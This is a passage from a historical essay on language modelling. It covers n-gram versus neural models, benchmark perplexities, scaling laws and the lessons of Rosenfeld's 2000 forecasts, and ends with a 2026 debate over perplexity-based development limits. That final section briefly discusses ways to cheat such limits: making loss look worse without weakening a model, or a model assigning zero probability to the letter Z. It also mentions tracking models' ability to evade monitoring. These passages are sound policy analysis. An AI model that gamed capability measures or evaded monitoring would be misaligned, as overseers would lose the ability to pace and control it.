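| Network with grammatical features | 131.3 | 110.0 |
| One recurrent network | 124.7 | 105.7 |
| Over 20 recurrent networks | 102.1 | 95.5 |

Even ten years on, a Montreal-type network on its own was barely better than a 5-gram model. Mixing the two worked much better because they make different mistakes. Adding grammatical features improved a neural network, but a recurrent network without them did better. A mixture of all the models had a perplexity of 83.5 and gave 63% of the weight to recurrent networks and 2% to the parser-based model. Mikolov and colleagues had tuned these weights on the test text, which made the result look better than it should, but a later mixture that set its weights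 from the words it had already processed reached 79.4.

Their second experiment addressed Goodman's finding that gains shrink as the training text grows. They trained on the *New York Times*, tested on the *Wall Street Journal*, and compared a 5-gram model with a mixture of the same model and a recurrent network:

| Training words | 5-gram | With network | Reduction in bits | Reduction in word errors |
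|---|---|---|---|---|
| 223,000 | 415 | 333 | 3.7% | |
| 675,000 | 390 | 298 | 4.5% | 10.9% |
| 2.2 million | 331 | 251 | 4.8% | 13.4% |
| 6.4 million | 283 | 200 | 6.1% | 14.0% |
| 37 million | 212 | 133 | 8.7% | 16.4% |

This time the gain grew with the amount of training text, and recognition errors fell along with perplexity. Mikolov (2012), in *Statistical Language Models Based on Neural Networks*, a talk at Google, gave an example in which a speech recogniser with a 5-gram model produced "In Tokyo foreign exchange trading yesterday the unit increased against the dollar". With the neural network, the recogniser correctly produced "yen" instead of "unit". "Tokyo" is too far back for a 5-gram model to use. The network also introduced errors, such as changing "the German mark" to "the German market".

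The network's advantage over a 5-gram model grew with more text only because Mikolov also enlarged the network. When he kept the hidden layer at 20 units and increased the text from about 100,000 words towards a billion, the advantage faded. With models trained on 400 million words of broadcast news, a speech recogniser had an error rate of 13.11% using a 4-gram model, 13.36% using a network with 40 hidden units, and 12.05% using one with 640.

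An n-gram model grows with its training text, because each new word sequence adds an entry to its tables. A neural network has only as many weights as its designer gives it, and a hidden layer of 20 units has to summarise everything so far in 20 numbers, however much text there is to learn from. Anyone who tested a small network on ever larger texts would have seen it stop improving, and might have blamed the method rather than the network's size. If the text and the number of weights both grow tenfold, training takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, so neural networks could make full use of large texts only as computers got faster and training methods improved.

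Mikolov's 2012 doctoral thesis still described n-grams as "basically state-of-the-art". Mikolov also thought it "unrealistically hard" to build models that could, just by reading huge amounts of text, come to understand it as people do.

### The same text for everyone

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues made models easier to compare when they released a free collection of about 0.8 billion words of news with *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). Everyone trained on the same text, so lower perplexity had to come from better or larger models.

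| Model | Year | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram, Kneser-Ney | 2013 | 67.6 | 6.1 |
| 8-gram, Kneser-Ney | 2014 | 62.9 | 6.0 |
| Recurrent network with 9-gram features | 2013 | 51.3 | 5.7 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network with gates | 2016 | 30.0 | 4.9 |
| Several networks combined | 2016 | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Transformer-XL | 2019 | 21.8 | 4.4 |

The 8-gram figure comes from *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) and shows how little n-grams could still gain from a longer window. The 2013 recurrent network was much better, but it took ten days to train on 24 processors, about 19 times the processor time of the 5-gram model. It also used n-gram features. A plain recurrent network with 2,048 hidden units scored 68.3 as late as 2015, slightly worse than the 5-gram model.

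In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues at Google finally beat n-grams by a wide margin. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks in which learned gates control what enters and stays in memory, so information about earlier words fades more slowly. Enlarging the LSTM's memory from 512 to 2,048 units lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 43.7. Their best single model reached 30.0 with a twentieth as many weights as the 2013 network.

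A later experiment suggests that the gates' longer memory doesn't explain the whole improvement. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) restricted an LSTM to a fixed window, like that of an n-gram model. With a window of about 12 preceding words, the restricted LSTM did nearly as well as an unrestricted one. Count-based models gain almost nothing beyond a window of about seven words on this text, so much of the LSTM's advantage came from making better use of nearby words. The benchmark can't show the value of longer contexts because its sentences are in random order.

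The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, replaced recurrence with attention. At each position, the network computes a query vector q, and for every position i up to that point a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It combines the values in a weighted average, where the weight of position i is

exp(q · kᵢ / √m) / (sum of exp(q · kⱼ / √m) over all these positions j)

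and m is the length of the key vectors. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts. In Bellegarda's sentence about the announcement, the network can use "stocks" directly when it predicts "fell", while a recurrent network has to carry the information through every word in between. A transformer can also process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

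According to a comparison in *H-Transformer-1D* (2021), Transformer-XL, a transformer with 800 million weights, lowered perplexity on the benchmark to 21.8. That is 1.6 bits per word below the 5-gram model, about twice the reduction Goodman got by combining every technique he could, even though he started from a weaker baseline.

The benchmark became less useful as models began to train on text from across the web. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) found that scores worsen over time as the news changes, and argued that news articles are a poor measure of language modelling.

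### Scaling laws

Mikolov's observation about size became a quantitative rule in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a transformer's cross-entropy falls smoothly and predictably as the number of weights, the amount of text and the compute increase, provided that none of them holds back the others. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula

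L = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

where L is the cross-entropy, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E, A and B are constants, and the exponents a and b are both about 0.3. If N stays fixed, more text shrinks only the last term, and the model saturates at E + A / Nᵃ. This is what happened to Mikolov's network with 20 hidden units. If N and D grow together, the curve keeps falling towards E, the part that no model of this kind can remove.

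Kaplan's group had recommended using most additional compute to make models larger. Hoffmann's group concluded that the training text should grow in the same proportion as the model. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but had trained on about a fifth as much text.

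### People against models

Rosenfeld saw people's ability to improve on models' predictions as evidence that models had far to go. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with neural models on text from the web. People were consistently worse than even small models such as GPT-2-large, both at guessing the next token and in perplexity.

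*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning, and that the models may have won by storing more general knowledge than any person has. The second point is a fair objection to a test of reasoning. It matters less for a test of language models, because Rosenfeld thought they lacked the very knowledge that helps predict the next word, and these models had acquired it from text.

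## Which of Rosenfeld's judgments held up, and what does that teach forecasters?

Most of what Rosenfeld wrote about n-grams was correct, but the methods he hoped would replace them never did. In the table, "right for the method, not for the field" means a judgment was true of n-grams but not of the models that came later.

| Judgment in 2000 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More text will bring little further gain to the models in use | N-grams improved slowly, up to about a trillion words; neural networks improved far more | Right for the method, not for the field |
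| Trigram models will saturate at a few billion words | The largest experiments used longer n-grams | Untested, but probably right for the method |
| People need to add knowledge of language by hand | Neural networks learned it from text | Wrong |
| Dimensionality reduction is promising | Latent semantic analysis never replaced n-grams, but neural models represent words as short vectors | Right about the idea, wrong about the method |
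| Dependency models are promising | Parsers improved n-gram models somewhat, but recurrent networks did better without them | Wrong |
| Whole-sentence models are promising | The leading models still predict one token at a time | Wrong |
| Text from other domains adds little | Large neural models learn from text of all kinds | Right for the method, not for the field |
| People easily improve on a model's predictions | Even small neural models now predict text better than people do | Right in 2000, but no longer |

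The first verdict is slightly generous. Buck and colleagues' English web model had 38% lower perplexity than its predecessor, a significant reduction by Rosenfeld's own rule of thumb, though the model used 5-grams and nearly a trillion training tokens.

Two of the failed recommendations addressed real weaknesses. Dependency models were meant to connect distant words, which a transformer does without a parser. Whole-sentence models were meant to capture properties such as agreement and coherence. Today's models still use the chain rule, and they write coherent sentences because each prediction can draw on all the preceding text.

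Coccaro and Jurafsky (1998), in *Towards Better Integration of Semantic Predictors in Statistical Language Modeling*, found that latent semantic analysis was good at predicting content words that suited the rest of a text, but bad at predicting frequent words. These include little words, such as "in" and "and", where people had most often improved on a recogniser's guesses.

### Text from other domains

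Rosenfeld's most discouraging figures come from telephone conversations. When researchers added 140 million words of broadcast news to a model trained on 2.5 million words of these conversations, it performed just a few percentage points better in a speech recogniser. Adding 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* was similarly disappointing.

An n-gram model benefits from extra text only where the same short sequences recur. People on the telephone seldom use the phrasing of broadcast news, so a count for "the central bank said" doesn't help predict what follows "yeah, I mean". Rosenfeld concluded that "our adaptation techniques are too crude", and he was right to blame the techniques rather than the text.

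Later models adapt with far less text. In Quanta Magazine's oral history of the field, the researcher Nazneen Rajani recalled her astonishment that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could learn a completely new task from three or four lines of ordinary language. The comparison with Rosenfeld's figures is rough, because GPT-3 had been trained on web text, which includes plenty of informal writing. So much less of what it was given afterwards was unfamiliar.

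### A ceiling on one method

One lesson for forecasters is that a field can keep improving after one of its methods plateaus. Rosenfeld's wording allowed for this, but a reader who applied his forecast to all language models would have been badly wrong.

The lesson that a plateau reflects the limits of a method doesn't tell forecasters when the method will be replaced. In June 2012, researchers met in Montréal for a workshop called *Will We Ever Really Replace the N-gram Model?*, which was still a reasonable question. By then, a forecaster who had predicted every year since 2000 that n-grams would remain the standard for another year would have been right about a dozen times in a row, while one who had relied on the lesson to predict a replacement within five years would have been wrong.

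A forecast of no change can also fail quickly. In October 2018, Google released BERT, a transformer that broke records on many language tests. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the "background assumption" was that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Twenty months after BERT, OpenAI released GPT-3, another transformer, which was more than 100 times as large as the company's previous version and much more capable. N-grams had lasted because no rival was good enough to justify the resources it needed, whereas anyone with enough money could build a larger transformer.

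### Does the advantage grow with scale?

A forecaster can look at how a method's advantage changes as the training text and the model grow. The advantage of Goodman's combined n-gram techniques shrank on larger texts, while that of Mikolov's recurrent networks more than doubled. It makes sense to expect more from a method whose advantage grows.

But few people in 2001 had the computing power to run the test. Even the Montreal group, after weeks of training on a cluster, got a misleading result, in which their model's advantage over n-grams was smaller on the larger corpus. Such a test is informative only if the model is big enough and trains for long enough, and in 2001 nobody knew what size or training time was sufficient.

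Watching other people's experiments takes less work than running your own. Bowman often checked the results that researchers submitted to a public leaderboard, noticed that more and more of them were "old or simple ideas scaled up", and concluded that scale was the main thing determining how far the models would go. This worked because many groups were by then paying for large training runs and publishing their scores on the same tests. Goodman had no such results to watch, so he had to run the comparisons himself.

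### Learning against built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), draws a broader lesson from 70 years of AI research. He argues that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve. But vastly more computation becomes available over a slightly longer time than a typical project lasts.

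Rosenfeld expected online text to grow exponentially, but he made the mistake of taking the models that would learn from it as given, so human knowledge seemed to be what was missing. His own review contains evidence against that remedy. Grouping words by hand into linguistic categories, such as parts of speech, usually didn't help, although grouping them by meaning often worked in narrow domains such as air travel. Established linguistic theories had been of "surprisingly little help". Rosenfeld thought this was probably because linguists try to separate what belongs to a language from what doesn't, while a language model has to estimate how probable each sentence is.

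The transformer took even less from linguistics. In the Quanta Magazine interviews, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled a talk in which Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, stressed how little the design drew on any insight into language. Raymond Mooney of the University of Texas still considers it conceptually the wrong model for language, but he had not realised that such a model "could do amazing things" with a lot of data.

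A serious objection is that people still contribute a great deal, though no longer by describing grammar. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better text made training 12 times as compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better models. The text improved partly because it was collected more broadly and partly because people devised better ways to extract, select and filter it.

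So more computation was not the only thing that mattered, even in the years after Sutton's essay. But these experiments were small, and the balance may be different in the largest models. Knowledge of which web pages are worth learning from is also very different from the grammars and word hierarchies that Rosenfeld wanted to encode. This knowledge helps a general method learn, which is compatible with Sutton's argument.

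Sutton's argument is also about the long run. A speech engineer in 2000 had to build a product for the computers of the time, and for that purpose a hand-written grammar for air travel enquiries could be well worth the effort.

Learned word vectors bear out only part of what Rosenfeld expected. He wrote that the vocabulary's "true" dimension was much lower than its size, and that models needed some measure of distance between words. Neural networks provide both. But he thought experts would have to help encode the measure of distance, and the networks instead learned it by predicting text.

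### What the measure leaves out

Rosenfeld wrote that the quality of a language model must ultimately be measured by its effect on the application it was designed for. In 2000 that usually meant the error rate of a speech recogniser, and Goodman's audit showed that better prediction reduced that rate too little to justify the effort. But a recogniser uses its language model only to choose between sentences that fit the same sound, so its error rate can't measure what else a much better predictor might do.

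Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on problems from recent doctoral students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine that work that had taken a student five years now looked as though it would take a month.

This lesson is hard to apply because nobody in 2000 could have measured abilities that no model yet had. Researchers could measure perplexity, which doesn't depend on any product, but they had no way to know which abilities would come with a given perplexity. They still have no way to know, which matters in a current dispute about how to limit AI development.

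On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training a language model as training a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Pachocki published the log-perplexity (cross-entropy per token) of OpenAI's models and proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure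 of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss (cross-entropy) "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. But developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems and write code, and pretraining loss doesn't measure any improvement from that stage.

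Models with similar loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives another of Kaplan's examples. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Kaplan would therefore also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

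Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models need the same number of bits to encode a text, but one splits it into 30% more tokens, that model's bits per token are 23% lower, although it predicts the text no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so its models would look closer to a limit than they are. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

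Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, just as an unsmoothed n-gram model's is on text containing a word pair absent from its training data. They expect auditors to notice anything so crude but worry about subtler tricks. They still support the proposal because it would slow development somewhat and companies could add other limits later.

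Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue if perplexity stopped improving. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts we can assume the same holds for the leading companies, but if it does, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. A forecaster who tracked only perplexity would then miss about half of that progress.

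### The problem of hindsight

All four lessons come from a case that people remember because the plateau broke. A review that correctly predicted stagnation would attract much less interest, so this case can't show how often plateaus break. To estimate that, a forecaster would need a list of plateau claims compiled before the outcomes were known.

Most of the alternatives in Rosenfeld's review never overtook n-grams. Decision trees, grammars, maximum entropy models, caches and all three of the directions he considered promising either failed or remained additions to the standard model. A sceptic who dismissed each of them would almost always have been right. Neural language models did overtake n-grams, but the review did not mention them.

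Forecasters also had no reliable way to pick the winner from what experts wrote. In 2000, Rosenfeld praised dependency models, latent semantic analysis and whole-sentence models in much the same language that Goodman used for neural networks a year later. Goodman's praise looks perceptive now, but at the time Rosenfeld's review was, if anything, the more natural guide to the field.

### The pretraining slowdown of 2024

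Late in 2024, journalists reported a similar plateau, saying that the leading AI companies were getting less and less from pretraining. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this when OpenAI released it early the next year. Its price per token was 10 to 15 times that of GPT-4o, and *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, calls the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". That goes too far. Scaling laws predict loss, not whether customers will find the improvement worth the price, and GPT-4.5 did have a lower loss than OpenAI's smaller models of the time.

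The figures OpenAI published in 2026 largely support the reports, at least for its own pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of OpenAI's models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they came out almost three years apart.

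But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast from about April 2024, months before the reports of a slowdown. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train heavily with reinforcement learning. So the plateau claim, much like Rosenfeld's forecast, held for the method but not for the whole field. This time, though, the alternative was already in use when people made the claim.

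Progress in pretraining then recovered too, which never happened with n-grams. From February 2026 the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. Some of this speed-up may be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but he notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

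The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the recovery. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the flat stretch came from one company's difficulties and is weak evidence about the limits of pretraining.

The capability index has a similar complication. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the curve by company and finds that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, while progress at Anthropic sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. A company that adopts a method late can seem to have plateaued, and when it catches up, the whole field can appear to accelerate a second time.
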